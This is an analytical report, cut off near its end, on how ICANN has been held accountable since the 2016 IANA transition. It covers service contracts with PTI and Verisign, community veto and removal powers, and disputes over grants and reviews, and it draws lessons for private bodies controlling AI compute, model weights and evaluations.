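# Accountability of private bodies that run critical AI infrastructure: what ICANN's record shows

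## Why a private body with public power needs designed accountability

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a private nonprofit corporation in California that coordinates the names and numbers computers use to find one another on the internet. It began work in 1998, and for most of the next eighteen years it carried out its most sensitive tasks under a contract with the United States government. That contract ended on 30 September 2016 and was replaced by a set of rules, most of them in ICANN's own bylaws, meant to keep the corporation answerable to the people who depend on it. Private companies and institutes now hold similar positions in artificial intelligence (AI). They own the computers that train the models, keep the models themselves, or run the tests that others rely on. ICANN's ten years under its own rules are evidence about which arrangements can constrain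 such a body.

### What ICANN controls

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as www.ntia.doc.gov into the numeric addresses that machines need in order to connect. A lookup starts at the right-hand end of the name, with the top-level domain (.com, .org, .uk and so on). The root zone, at the top of the system, is the master list of all top-level domains and the addresses of their servers. A computer that has no stored entry for .org queries a root server to find the .org servers, then queries those for the rest of the name. If someone deleted .org from the root zone, every website and mailbox under it would become unreachable by name as stored copies of the old entry expired. The company or nonprofit that runs a top-level domain is called its registry, and the registries of .com, .org and similar domains operate under contracts with ICANN.

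Upkeep of the root zone is one of the IANA functions, which take their name from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The others are the allocation of numeric addresses to five regional bodies, which pass them on, and the upkeep of protocol parameters, the agreed code numbers that let software from different makers work together. This is record-keeping. As NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) described it, ICANN applies policies that the users of the records develop, and its board cannot change them alone. (NTIA is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the agency of the US Commerce Department that held the contract.)

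The contested decisions are about which new top-level domains will exist, who will run them, and on what terms. *The IANA Transition at Five* (Rosenzweig 2021) called ICANN a natural monopoly because the network would become unstable with more than one DNS. A registry that loses a dispute with ICANN cannot move its domain to another root and expect internet users to switch to that root.

### Accountability and capture

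Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined accountability as a relation in which a body must explain its conduct to someone who can question and judge it, and in which the body may face consequences. An observer can check whether a body meets this definition, which is narrower than the term's use in political speech, where it can mean almost any good quality in an institution.

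The explanation must be obligatory, so a company that publishes a report only when it suits it does not qualify. The explanation must also go to a particular judge, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, and not to the public at large. Bovens required only that consequences be possible. They can be informal, and they can come from a third party. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave the punishment to parliament.

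The definition excludes transparency and participation, which are often treated as accountability. Accountability requires transparency, but published documents have no effect unless someone in particular has the task of judging them. Participants advise a body before it decides, for example by commenting on a draft policy, while accountability concerns what the body has already done.

Capture means steady control of a body's decisions by one interest at the expense of those the body is meant to serve. Winning a single dispute on the merits is not capture. Accountability alone does not prevent capture. A regulator that must explain itself only to the firms that pay its fees, and faces consequences only from them, still meets Bovens's definition of accountability. The risk of capture also depends on who judges the body and whether several interests with different aims share that role. Before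 the 2016 handover, Rosenzweig, a consultant with clients in the domain business and a declared sceptic, feared capture both by foreign governments and by the registries whose fees fund ICANN.

### ICANN's founding and the United States contract

Before ICANN existed, researchers at the University of Southern California kept the internet's central records under contract to the US Defense Department's research agency. In July 1997 President Clinton directed the Secretary of Commerce to privatise the DNS. NTIA gave the reasons in a June 1998 policy statement, which Drazek, Carter and colleagues (2022) reproduce in a history written by participants in the later reforms. Domain registration lacked competition, trademark owners and domain holders were fighting over names, and a growing share of users lived outside the United States. New top-level domains had also become valuable, and even before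 ICANN was created, there were complaints that the people who decided on them were not formally accountable to the internet community.

Private-sector groups formed ICANN that year, and in the autumn it signed a memorandum of understanding with NTIA. From 2000, a series of contracts, which cost the government nothing, named ICANN as the operator of the IANA functions. Formally, the contracts gave the government little to do. For each change to the root zone, NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its procedures and then authorised Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone file and also runs .com, to make the change. NTIA called this role "limited and clerical in nature". NTIA had no part in the number and protocol records, and no legal authority to regulate ICANN.

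NTIA wrote that description in 2016, while defending its decision to leave, and it understates the government's power over ICANN. Each time the contract expired, the government could decline to renew it or choose another operator. In 2012 it opened the work to competition, and the contract that followed included terms for moving the work to a successor. ICANN had reason to fear losing the contract, though the government never took it away. American influence also extended beyond the contract's terms. According to Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance and a long-time participant in it, that influence had stopped a proposed .xxx domain by 2009, among other things.

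### The "ICANN, Inc." argument

Most private bodies do not need a government contract of this kind because others can hold them accountable. Shareholders can vote out a company's directors, and the members of a nonprofit can often do the same. Dissatisfied customers and donors can leave. Courts and regulators can reverse a body's decisions or penalize it for them. In *ICANN, Inc.* (2009), Mueller argued that none of these checks applied to ICANN, which combined a corporation's independence with control of something the whole internet needed.

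ICANN has no shareholders, and it retreated from giving internet users a comparable role. In 1998 the Commerce Department insisted that ICANN build a membership that would elect half the board, and internet users voted in 2000. Near the end of 2002 ICANN abolished the membership. A Nominating Committee, which vets candidates in secret, took over choosing most directors, and a fifteen-person advisory committee became responsible for representing individual users. Each committee appointed some of the other's members.

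Competition could not hold ICANN accountable, since the only way to leave was to build a rival root, which Mueller considered costly and unlikely. There was little regulation either. ICANN had to obey California's nonprofit law, and it had an arbitration procedure, the Independent Review Process, but the result did not bind the board. Only one company had used the procedure by then, and the company's head put the cost at five million dollars. Mueller thought regulation was weak because rules imposed by one country would lack legitimacy everywhere else, and a treaty would take years to negotiate.

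ICANN did offer more opportunities to participate than any other private corporation Mueller knew, through open meetings, comment periods, advisory bodies, and travel money for some volunteers. His central claim is that participation displaced accountability. The board could invite everyone's views, accept the ones it liked, and cite the number of participants as proof of its legitimacy.

Two events in 2009 served as evidence, along with the end of the elections. Noncommercial groups were due to receive six seats in a reform of the council that makes policy for domains such as .com and .org. After business and trademark interests objected, the board let the noncommercial groups elect three members and chose the other three itself. Its appointees included the president of an association of large corporate telecommunications users and a trademark lawyer for the American Red Cross. The same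 year, the Commerce Department gave up its general supervision of ICANN in exchange for an Affirmation of Commitments, under which review teams would examine ICANN's performance every three years. ICANN's president or the head of its board would choose the reviewers jointly with the chair of its governmental committee. Most reviewers would come from ICANN's own constituent groups, and the board could reject their recommendations.

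Mueller's description of the board's freedom is hard to dispute, since the board could rewrite most of its own rules by a two-thirds vote without having to consult anyone. His claim that no outside discipline applied goes a little too far, because his own summary table rates external accountability as "weak", not absent, and the IANA contract still had seven years to run. His explanation is also harder to prove than his facts, since ICANN took its habit of open discussion partly from the engineering bodies that write internet standards, and those bodies had no board to protect. He did not accuse anyone of a deliberate plan, and he thought ICANN was better with its open channels than without them. He wanted to add harder controls by reconsidering membership, strengthening the Independent Review Process, and perhaps creating a way to recall directors.

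### The handover

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it meant to give up its role. Pressure had been building for some time. At a United Nations telecommunications conference in 2012, governments had debated more state control over internet policy without reaching agreement, and in 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance damaged trust in the United States as a neutral steward, although the surveillance had nothing to do with ICANN. NTIA asked ICANN to convene the interested parties and produce a plan. The plan had to have broad support, and it had to:

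- support the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments make policy together;
- keep the DNS secure and stable;
- meet the needs of those who use the IANA functions;
- keep the internet open.

NTIA also ruled out any plan that would replace it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation. This excluded a public regulator, the usual answer to an unaccountable monopoly, and is the main reason the replacement had to be designed from scratch.

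The announcement surprised most of the people around ICANN. Many supported the idea but doubted that ICANN could stand alone, and they noticed that the early plans covered the IANA functions but not the board's conduct. At ICANN's London meeting in June 2014, the groups that make policy for generic domains, including registries, trademark owners and noncommercial users, issued their first joint statement. They demanded a way to hold the board to account after NTIA's oversight ended. That demand led to the Cross Community Working Group on Enhancing ICANN Accountability (CCWG-Accountability), which started in December 2014. By February 2016, its 28 members and 175 participants had held more than 221 calls or meetings (Jett, 2016, *CCWG-Accountability Delivers Report to Chartering Organizations*). Two outside law firms advised the group, and it tested its ideas against written failure scenarios,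 or stress tests.

The working group had leverage that no later reformer of ICANN has had. The plan for the naming functions was expressly conditional on the accountability reforms, so ICANN could not become independent without them. CCWG-Accountability's *Supplemental Final Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* (2016) put first the reforms that had to be in place or firmly promised before the contract lapsed, and left the rest, including staff accountability and better transparency, for later. The group believed its new powers would be enough to force the second batch through, but those reforms moved much more slowly once the government had left. Drazek and colleagues record that much of the batch was still on ICANN's list of unfinished work five years after the handover, although they judge the reforms a success overall.

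NTIA approved the plan in June 2016 after checking it against its own conditions and a standard framework for internal controls. It had also asked corporate governance experts whether governments or other outsiders could capture ICANN under the new rules. In its published summary, NTIA assured readers that no government or group of governments could do so.

### The mechanisms adopted in 2016

Some of the mechanisms were new in 2016, and the working group strengthened or carried over older ones. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) have separate articles on accountability and review, the ombudsman, and the Empowered Community.

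- Limited mission: ICANN may do only what its bylaws list, and may not regulate the content of websites or services.
- Fundamental Bylaws: the core rules change only if three quarters of the board and the Empowered Community agree.
- Empowered Community: a legal association of five ICANN groups can block certain board decisions and remove directors.
- Independent Review Process: outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its articles or bylaws, and courts can enforce the ruling.
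- Reconsideration Request: an affected party can make the board look again at a decision by the board or staff.
- Specific Reviews: community teams periodically examine ICANN's accountability, its security work, competition among domains, and its data on domain holders.
- Inspection and investigation: any one of the five groups can inspect the accounts, and three together can force an outside audit over suspected fraud or gross mismanagement.
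- Document disclosure: anyone can ask for ICANN's internal documents and challenge a refusal.
- Ombudsman: an official within ICANN looks into complaints of unfair treatment.
- Service contracts and separability: the IANA functions run under agreements with performance terms, and the users of each function have a route to replace the operator.
- Limits on governments: they remain advisers, and the board owes special deference only to advice to which no member government formally objects.

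In light of Mueller's argument, much of the list reads as a set of substitutes, with removal of directors standing in for shareholders, separability for competition, and binding arbitration for a regulator or a court. The working group did not revive membership, and even asked ICANN to delete the notion of members from its articles of incorporation.

Informed people disagree about the result. Mueller himself joined Drazek and colleagues in finding that the reforms appeared to work as intended, while Rosenzweig, a year earlier, had called the promised accountability unfulfilled. The rules are still in use. In July 2026 the Empowered Community certified its approval of changes the board had proposed in May to two articles of the Fundamental Bylaws.

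### The same problem in AI

Private bodies control critical AI infrastructure in several ways. A compute provider supplies the chips, data centres or cloud capacity on which AI models are trained and run, so it can decide who gets to build a large model, at what price, and whose service stops when a contract ends. Those decisions affect developers and anyone whose hospital, bank or government office runs on the rented machines. Whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model and decide who else may use it, under what restrictions, and how well to guard it against theft. Outsiders bear part of the harm from a bad decision, because nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy. An evaluator tests models and publishes findings that customers, insurers or regulators rely on because they cannot repeat the tests themselves, so a lenient verdict passes the risk to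 people who had no say in it. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* summarises a 2025 book in which Mueller argues that ICANN, for all its faults, shows that non-state bodies can look after critical infrastructure, and warns against assuming that state control is the best answer to fears about AI. However, his example is a nonprofit that keeps a list, while most of the companies that control compute and model weights have shareholders, rivals and far more money at stake.

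## Service contracts and the power to replace the operator

The reformers wanted the users of the IANA records to inherit some version of the government's power to choose another operator. ICANN could not realistically dismiss itself, so the work needed a separate operator that could be replaced. For domain names, that operator is an ICANN subsidiary called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which does the daily work under a written contract with ICANN.

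### Public Technical Identifiers

PTI is a California nonprofit whose only member, ICANN, elects its directors. ICANN and PTI signed the *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) on the day the government's contract ended. ICANN's bylaws limit its power to change this arrangement. ICANN may not dissolve PTI, merge it or change the size of its board if the Empowered Community objects. It also may not change the contract's main terms if majorities on two ICANN councils object. One council belongs to the ccNSO, the body for country domains such as .uk, and the other to the GNSO, which makes policy for generic domains such as .com. The main terms include the grounds for ending the contract and the rule that PTI's fees reflect its direct costs.

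The weakness is that ICANN has to enforce the contract against a company it controls. *The IANA Stewardship Transition and the Vanishing Counterparty*, a BTW Media commentary, asked who would have "the authority, standing and practical ability" to replace a failed operator. Customers can complain and monitors can publish poor results, but only ICANN can end the contract. The oversight steps in the bylaws exist largely to make it act.

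### From a monthly report to a new operator

The contract sets service levels for PTI's handling of requests, such as a registry's request to change the addresses of its servers. PTI publishes its results every month, along with an audit report that lists each request to change the root zone and its status.

A Customer Standing Committee checks PTI's results. Its four core members come from the registries, two from generic domains and two from country domains. PTI and other ICANN groups send liaisons. The members know the work, and their own businesses suffer if PTI does it badly. If they find a problem that PTI does not fix, they ask it for a corrective action plan. *Moving Forward with the Remedial Action Procedures* (MacGillivray, 2017) set out this step while the committee was drafting its procedure. If PTI fails to deliver the plan or keep to it, the committee can escalate the problem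 through PTI's board, ICANN's chief executive and ICANN's board, according to ICANN's *Overview of Remedial Action Procedures*.

The ICANN board must convene an IANA Naming Function Review about every five years, even if nothing has gone wrong. The review team has twelve voting members from across ICANN, five of whom represent registries. It examines PTI's performance and whether the contract still suits the customers. Any one member appointed by the generic registries can keep a recommendation about a service specific to those registries out of the report, and any member appointed by the ccNSO can do the same for country domains. The rule stops outsiders from redesigning a service they do not use, but it also lets one satisfied registry representative suppress a criticism that everyone else on the team supports.

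Replacing PTI because of poor performance would take four further steps:

1. **A special review.** The committee's remedial procedures must first have failed. The two councils then consult the other ICANN groups, and each must approve the review by a supermajority (two thirds by default in the country-code council).
2. **A separation working group.** The review team recommends creating one. Both councils must approve by supermajority, then the ICANN board, and the Empowered Community can veto the board's approval. A periodic review can also start the process here.
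3. **A decision to seek another operator.** The group has thirteen voting members, six of them chosen to represent registries. It may recommend a tender, or another remedy such as reorganising PTI. Its recommendation needs the same approvals.
4. **A choice of operator.** The group examines the bids, which may include one from PTI, and recommends a winner. The same approvals apply again. ICANN must then sign a contract on substantially the recommended terms and bear the cost, and it may not raise registry fees to pay for the switch.

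Replacing the operator this way takes at least four supermajority votes in each council and three approvals from ICANN's board. The board can refuse an approval only by a two-thirds vote. If it refuses, it must hold a community forum and decide again within 45 days, but the bylaws expressly allow it to refuse again. The board can therefore block separation, and its opponents would have to turn to other powers, such as removing directors.

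### What the reviews found

No one has taken even the first of these steps against PTI. ICANN's *The Customer Standing Committee is defined in Bylaws Article 17* records that the committee first met on 6 October 2016 and had never needed its remedial procedures. ICANN's *IFR Final Report* (2021), from the first periodic review, found that PTI ran efficiently and met its customers' needs.

The second team reached the same conclusion. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Final Report* (2025) identified no performance deficiencies and no complaints that had reached the ombudsman. Nobody raised a performance problem when the team asked for feedback at an open meeting in November 2024. None of the team's four recommendations concerned slow or faulty work. Two dealt with the contract's wording on DNSSEC, the digital signatures that let a computer check that DNS data is genuine. In another,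 the team asked ICANN to publish the contract with its amendments, because it had spent time on points already settled by amendments it could not easily find. The last concerned the timing of reviews. ICANN's board approved all four in September 2025, and according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, a planning group gave them the highest priority in January 2026.

This is a good record, though the second review did not test it as thoroughly as the bylaws require. The team was supposed to compare PTI's service-level results with those of the previous review period, but it did not, because it considered the first team's recommendations unlikely to have affected the results. The review could have missed a gradual decline, although the monthly checks might have caught it.

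The team also found that PTI had several times appeared to miss a target when a customer's own system or process had caused the delay, so someone had to examine each case before calling it a failure. Whoever assesses an operator's performance needs to understand the work, even for a service as simple as updating records.

The reviews are also narrow. During the consultation on the second review, commenters asked the team to look at the security of the hardware that protects cryptographic keys. ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Review 2* (2025) reports that the team considered this beyond its scope and thought ICANN should pass it to the appropriate authorities.

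### The 2026 amendments

The changes that the Empowered Community approved in July 2026 came out of this routine work. Article 17 of the bylaws governs the Customer Standing Committee. Alejandra Reynoso of the Empowered Community's administration explained at a public forum in June 2026 that all four members had to attend for the committee to have a quorum (ICANN, 2026). The amendment lets members and liaisons have alternates. It also changes the review of the committee's effectiveness from every three years to every five. Some operating details move from the bylaws to the committee's charter, according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026). The charter is easier to change because simple majorities on the two councils can amend it after public comment.

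The amendment to Article 18 counts the five years between naming function reviews from the day the previous review team delivers its final report to the board. The old rule started the count when the board convened that review. ICANN's deputy general counsel, Samantha Eisner, told the forum that this left only about three and a half years to carry out recommendations and see their effects. The second review had started soon after ICANN finished acting on the first.

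Neither amendment reduces anyone's powers, but outside checks on PTI will be less frequent. The board convened the second review in September 2023, so the third was due by September 2028. Because the second team delivered its final report in 2025, the third can now wait until 2030. The new rule also creates a new risk, because if a team never finishes its report, the next review never comes due. The review team saw this and told the board to put controls in place against stalled reviews.

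### Number registries and protocol engineers

Two groups of users have a shorter process for leaving ICANN. The five regional address bodies proposed keeping ICANN as operator under a contract with them, according to the *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal*, the combined plan that the coordinating group ICG sent to the US government. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a memorandum of understanding with ICANN covering the protocol parameters.

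These users hold their own agreements, which give them exit rights they can use without the consent of ICANN's councils. The separation process in the bylaws covers only names. ICANN's *License Agreement IANA IPR* (2016), a draft licence for the intellectual property connected with IANA, was a template for three separate communities, each with its own service agreement. The design would let one community change operators while the others stayed. Domain registries had no comparable body outside ICANN that could sign for all of them, which helps to explain why their process for replacing the operator is so much longer.

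### The root zone maintainer

Verisign, not PTI, publishes the root zone. After PTI checks a requested change, Verisign edits the file, signs it cryptographically and distributes it to the operators of the root servers. Verisign used to do this under an agreement with the Commerce Department. Since the transition it has worked for ICANN under the *Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2016), with monthly reports on measures such as how quickly it publishes changes. The naming function reviews do not cover this work.

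The agreement runs for eight years and renews automatically. After five years, either side may start the search for a successor. ICANN may start earlier if Verisign leaves a serious breach uncorrected for 30 days. It may also start after three years if a consensus-based community process recommends this to its board, but the agreement does not oblige ICANN to follow the recommendation.

ICANN would have little time to replace Verisign. It has 60 days to convene a committee that will draft a tender. It must then allow at least 40 days for public comment, up to 60 for revision, at least 30 for bids and up to 90 to examine them. Those periods total 280 days, not counting the time needed to write the tender or get the board's approval. Verisign may stop work after 365 days unless both sides agree otherwise, so ICANN would have at most 85 days to sign a contract and move the root zone unless it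 finished the early stages ahead of schedule. In 2016, according to Drazek and colleagues, the trial of a new root zone system alone took 90 days, and it did not involve a new company. If no suitable bidder came forward, ICANN would have to try to build the capacity to do the job itself temporarily.

Verisign, which has maintained the root zone since 1993, announced that it and ICANN had renewed their agreement on 20 October 2024, at the end of its first term, for another eight years. ICANN's *First Amendment to the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2024) kept most of the old terms but added tests of both sides' continuity plans, at least every second year from 2025. It also requires a yearly review of the plans for handing the work to a successor. Verisign writes those plans and has sole discretion over updates, though it must consider ICANN's comments in good faith. ICANN can read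 the full plans by appointment but may not publish them until one side has formally begun a transition. Verisign therefore controls the instructions for a handover from which it has the most to lose, and a potential rival cannot study them in advance.

### Is the threat credible?

PTI's good record does not show that the threat of replacement works. Its staff may do careful work because they fear losing the contract, or because the task is manageable and its customers watch closely. Verisign has another motive, because a failure at the root would also damage .com, its main business. The threat has also become harder to carry out, since users must now win a series of votes, whereas the government could once seek another operator on its own authority.

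Replacing an operator such as PTI or a cloud provider depends in practice on whether customers can measure its work and move their data elsewhere, and whether another operator is ready to take over. PTI's work is easy to measure because its task is narrow, it reports monthly, and the registries notice when a change is late. This monitoring probably does more to maintain standards than the remote prospect of separation, because customers can raise small problems long before anyone needs to consider a new operator.

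Most of the data can be moved to a new operator. Verisign must publish the root zone file, so no operator can withhold it from a successor. During the transition, a working-group draft listed what else ICANN would give a successor, including the history of requests and the records of its notification system. It also mentioned a 2010 plan for handing over the root key, which anchors the digital signatures for the whole DNS. The key would be the hardest item to move because computers around the world store its public half. A successor would have to take over the existing key securely or get those computers to accept a new one.

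The current arrangements lack a ready substitute. The bylaws provide for a tender to replace PTI but do not require a standby operator, and nobody has practised handing either job to an outsider. The second review team suggested publishing the transition plan for PTI's work and the date of the plan's latest review, but only as an incidental finding. Publishing the plan and occasionally rehearsing with another operator would do more to make replacement believable than another round of votes would, although a rehearsal with live cryptographic keys would carry its own risks.

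Even if a substitute were ready, replacing the operator that updates the root zone would not change ICANN's contested decisions about top-level domains, because the new operator would also be ICANN's contractor. The change would not help a company that had lost a dispute over a new domain, for example. The naming function reviews are not allowed to examine the policies behind those decisions, or how ICANN enforces its contracts with registries.

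## Community power to veto decisions and remove directors

The reformers created the Empowered Community to give ICANN's users the power over its board that they needed to influence the contested decisions. Its five groups have approved bylaw changes several times since 2016, but they have never vetoed a board decision or removed a director. No group had tried to use these powers against the board before June 2025, according to the trade-press report *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* (Murphy, 2025).

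### A designator without members

State law gives members of a California nonprofit rights beyond any in its bylaws, such as the right to sue on its behalf. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* cites Article 23 of ICANN's bylaws, under which ICANN has no members in the statutory sense.

California law also lets a nonprofit's bylaws give an outside party, called a designator, the power to choose directors without becoming a member. Under the bylaws ICANN adopted in May 2016, the Empowered Community is the sole designator of every director except the president, who sits on the board automatically. Some AI companies use a related arrangement in which a trust elects directors.

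The Empowered Community is a California nonprofit association, but little more than a legal shell. It cannot own property or have officers or employees, and its address is ICANN's head office. Each of the five groups sends one representative, who may act only on the group's instructions. The association has no powers beyond those in ICANN's articles and bylaws, and it cannot dissolve without the board's approval.

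The association's legal status allows it to go to court to enforce its rights if ICANN refuses to comply with a decision. ICANN has agreed in advance not to dispute that the association is a legal person. Each director also signs a resignation before taking a seat, and it takes effect once the community makes a final decision to remove that director. A removed director should therefore have little to dispute in court.

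The association has real power to remove directors but not to choose them, because it must appoint everyone the nominating bodies put forward. The Nominating Committee, whose role Mueller criticised in 2009, fills eight of the sixteen voting seats. The groups for addresses, country domains and generic domains fill two each, the individual users' group fills one, and the president holds the last. If the board votes to remove one of its own members without cause, the association must consent "without deliberation".

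### Five participants and nine powers

The bylaws call the five groups Decisional Participants. Each has one vote:

- the Address Supporting Organization (ASO), for the regional address bodies;
- the ccNSO, for country domains;
- the GNSO, for generic domains, which includes registries, the registrars that sell names to the public, trademark owners, other businesses and noncommercial users;
- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for individual internet users;
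- the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), for governments.

Together they have nine powers:

1. appoint and remove individual directors, other than the president;
2. recall the whole board, again except the president;
3. reject budgets, operating plans and strategic plans;
4. reject changes to ordinary bylaws;
5. approve changes to the Fundamental Bylaws or the articles of incorporation, and any sale of substantially all of ICANN's assets;
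6. reject changes to the governance of PTI;
7. make the board reconsider its refusal of a recommendation from a naming function review or from the process for replacing PTI;
8. start a Reconsideration Request, mediation or an Independent Review Process case in the community's name;
9. enforce all of these, in court if necessary.

The community cannot veto the board's decisions on particular top-level domains or registry contracts. If the board awarded a domain to the wrong applicant, the community could only complain, go to arbitration or threaten to remove directors.

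### Thresholds and deadlines

Unlike the vetoes in items 3, 4 and 6, the approval power in item 5 requires the board to get community support before it can amend a Fundamental Bylaw. The community must hold a public forum, and at least three participants must support the amendment. Participants have 21 days after the forum period to answer. ICANN's *Approval Action Decision Period* (2026), a reminder to the five representatives, warned that a participant that did not answer in time would count as abstaining, which makes it harder for the board to get approval.

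With a veto, silence helps the board. The decision stands unless its opponents complete four stages in about ten weeks:

1. **Petition, 21 days.** After the board gives notice of its decision, an individual asks one of the participants to oppose it, and that participant must accept the petition. A petition against a budget or plan must rest on a significant issue that someone raised during the public comment period.
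2. **Second supporter, 7 days.** At least one other participant must support the petition, or it ends there.
3. **Forum, 21 days.** The community discusses the petition in public, and the bylaws expect directors and staff to attend and respond. Except for budgets, the forum can wait for ICANN's next public meeting.
4. **Final decision, 21 days.** Each participant supports the veto, objects to it or abstains.

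The number of supporters depends on the decision:

| Action | Participants needed to reach a forum | Support needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to a Fundamental Bylaw | None; the board proposes it | Three participants |
| Veto a change to an ordinary bylaw | Two | Three |
| Veto a budget, plan or PTI governance change | Two | Four |
| Start a community Reconsideration Request | Two | Three |
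| Remove a director chosen by the Nominating Committee | Two | Three |
| Remove a director chosen by one of the groups | That group alone | Three quarters of that group |
| Recall the whole board | Three | Four |

All of these actions except removal by a single group also fail if more than one participant objects. If a bylaw change comes solely from a policy that one of the groups developed, that group must be among those who approve or veto it.

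The seven-day stage is especially tight for volunteer groups that must consult their members. ICANN's *Rejection Actions*, a guide for the country-code group, says the group's council must "decide quickly" at this stage. In the final stage, the council must decide by day 14 because its members then have a week to overrule it. The guide says any veto needs three supporters, but the bylaws require four for budgets and plans.

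The rest of the community cannot individually remove any of the seven directors whom the groups nominate unless that director's own group agrees. Within the GNSO, the council has one house for registries and registrars and another for everyone else, and a single house can make the decision. GNSO Council (2025) voting rules require three quarters of a house to approve a notice to remove the director in that house's seat. The registries and registrars could therefore credibly threaten to remove the director they chose, for any reason, even though directors have a duty to serve ICANN and not the group that nominated them. The rule makes these directors more accountable to those who chose them, but it also lets companies that ICANN oversees put pressure on a board member.

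A group that wants to remove a director must first invite the director and the board's chair to discuss the complaint. If the attempt reaches a forum and fails, the director cannot face another removal petition of that kind for the rest of the term.

### The arithmetic of a coalition

To illustrate how demanding these thresholds are, suppose each of the five participants independently supports a proposal with probability one half. Of the 32 equally likely combinations, ten have exactly three supporters, five have exactly four, and one has all five. The chance of at least three supporters is therefore 16/32, or 50%, and the chance of at least four is 6/32, or 18.75%.

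The limit on objections does not change the second figure, because four supporters leave only one participant who could object, but it does lower the first. If each participant that does not support a proposal is equally likely to object or abstain, the other two will both object in a quarter of the cases with exactly three supporters, and the chance of success falls to 13.5/32, about 42%. If every participant that withholds support objects, three supporters are never enough, and the chance falls to 18.75%, the same as the second figure.

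A veto petition starts with one supporter, the participant that accepted it. If each of the other four is as likely as not to join, as in the same model, the chance that at least one does is 15/16, or almost 94%. ALAC has filed two petitions against the board, and neither gained a second supporter. Under the model, the chance of two such failures would have been 1 in 256.

The model fails partly because the groups do not decide independently. Their leaders meet, they read the same staff papers, and they often discuss a problem with the board long before anyone files a petition. If all five always voted alike, finding three supporters would be as hard as finding four. So the thresholds are easier to meet than the model predicts when the board offends everyone, but almost impossible to meet for a group that has already failed to persuade the others.

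The assumption of even odds is also unrealistic. To support a petition, a group has to hold a vote and give notice by the deadline. If it does nothing, it abstains. Joining a challenge to the board also strains relationships among people who work together for years.

### The approvals

The community first used its approval power on a housekeeping matter. In 2017 the board wanted to move Reconsideration Requests from its governance committee to a new committee. Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017) reports that, at the forum that June, the address group had no concerns and ALAC's chair wanted more detail about the new committee's scope. The GNSO was still working out how to choose its representative, and both the GNSO and the governments had difficulty fitting the procedure into their own ways of working. The community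 still approved the change that year, and it approved another amendment in 2023.

The Empowered Community certificate for the July 2026 amendments on PTI's oversight lists four supporters, which do not include the governments' committee. An amendment needs three supporters, and silence counts as abstention. One inactive participant therefore doesn't prevent approval, but three could block an amendment that nobody opposed.

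### The Grant Program dispute

The community came closest to blocking the board in a dispute over ICANN's Grant Program. ICANN planned to use the program to give away $217 million it had raised by auctioning registry contracts during its 2012 expansion of top-level domains. The working group that designed the program feared that rejected applicants would appeal and that legal fees would use up the fund, so it recommended a bylaw change to exclude grant decisions from Reconsideration Requests and the Independent Review Process.

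Murphy, who covered the dispute as it developed, reports that the board first agreed and then chose a different method. The program's terms would require applicants to give up their right to appeal. This required no bylaw change, so the Empowered Community did not have to approve it. After protests, the board said it would also propose an amendment, but its draft went well beyond grants. The draft would have let future cross-community working groups recommend further exceptions to the appeal procedures, which the board could accept without amending the bylaws each time. If the community had approved the amendment, it would have lost its vote on those later exceptions.

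In November 2023 the Intellectual Property Constituency, the GNSO group for trademark and other rights holders, filed a Reconsideration Request asking ICANN to reverse its decision to "contract around" the appeal rules and to narrow the amendment. A board committee rejected the request because the constituency had not shown how the board's actions harmed it specifically and had only speculated about future harm. Susan Payne, who represented the constituency on the GNSO Council, replied that a process that cut the GNSO out of a change to a Fundamental Bylaw was harmful in itself. She had looked for other groups to join the request, but none had the money.

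The public comments on the draft, which Murphy reported in April 2024, overwhelmingly opposed it. Registries and registrars sided with the business and intellectual property groups that usually oppose them. The registries argued that the proposal created "an alternative path for amending the Bylaws", and the registrars objected to giving working groups the power to disallow appeals. ALAC was the exception, writing that it "strongly supports" the amendment because it believed the draft's three conditions would allow only exceptions that the Empowered Community would have approved anyway.

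In May the GNSO Council discussed whether the Empowered Community should bring a case against ICANN in its own name, at ICANN's expense. Jeff Neuman, a liaison to the council, warned that this could mean years of litigation without progress. The council did not need to decide, because by August ICANN had withdrawn the broad version of its proposal and published one that covered only decisions to approve or refuse a grant. The board adopted the narrower version in November 2024, and on 9 January 2025 the Empowered Community certified that all its participants except the address group had approved it.

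This is the best evidence that the community's powers can change what the board does. The Intellectual Property Constituency's complaint to the board failed, but a similar objection succeeded once the board needed votes. The comparison is imperfect because many more groups had joined in by then, and the board might have retreated from such broad opposition even if it had not needed votes. No one counted votes on the first draft. The GNSO could not have blocked it alone and ALAC supported it, so rejection was probable but not certain when the board gave way.

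The power also protects people less well if they have no vote of their own in the Empowered Community. Grant applicants have no such vote, and the version that passed still removed a right of appeal they had.

### The first petition against the board

The next dispute was about whether the board had to follow a deadline in the bylaws. A community team was supposed to begin the fourth review of ICANN's accountability and transparency in April 2024. The board postponed it for up to a year while recommendations from earlier reviews remained unfinished, then postponed it indefinitely on 19 May 2025. A month later, ALAC asked the other participants to join it in a community Reconsideration Request for the board to reverse the delay.

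The request was a mild use of the community's powers, because even if three participants had supported it, the board would still have chosen whether to change its decision. ALAC needed support from one more participant by 10 July to reach a public forum, but no other participant gave it.

Nearly nine years after the Empowered Community was created, some of its participants were not ready to respond when ALAC sought support for a Community Reconsideration Request. The ccNSO Council's *Petition to support ALAC's Community Reconsideration Request* (2025) records that the country-code group had no procedure for this kind of petition. Its chair, Alejandra Reynoso, proposed using the veto procedure, with a week for members' comments and a decision on 8 July. The GNSO Council's chair suggested adapting a draft motion written for arbitration cases. That council's regular meeting fell on the day of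 the deadline, but the cut-off for submitting motions had already passed.

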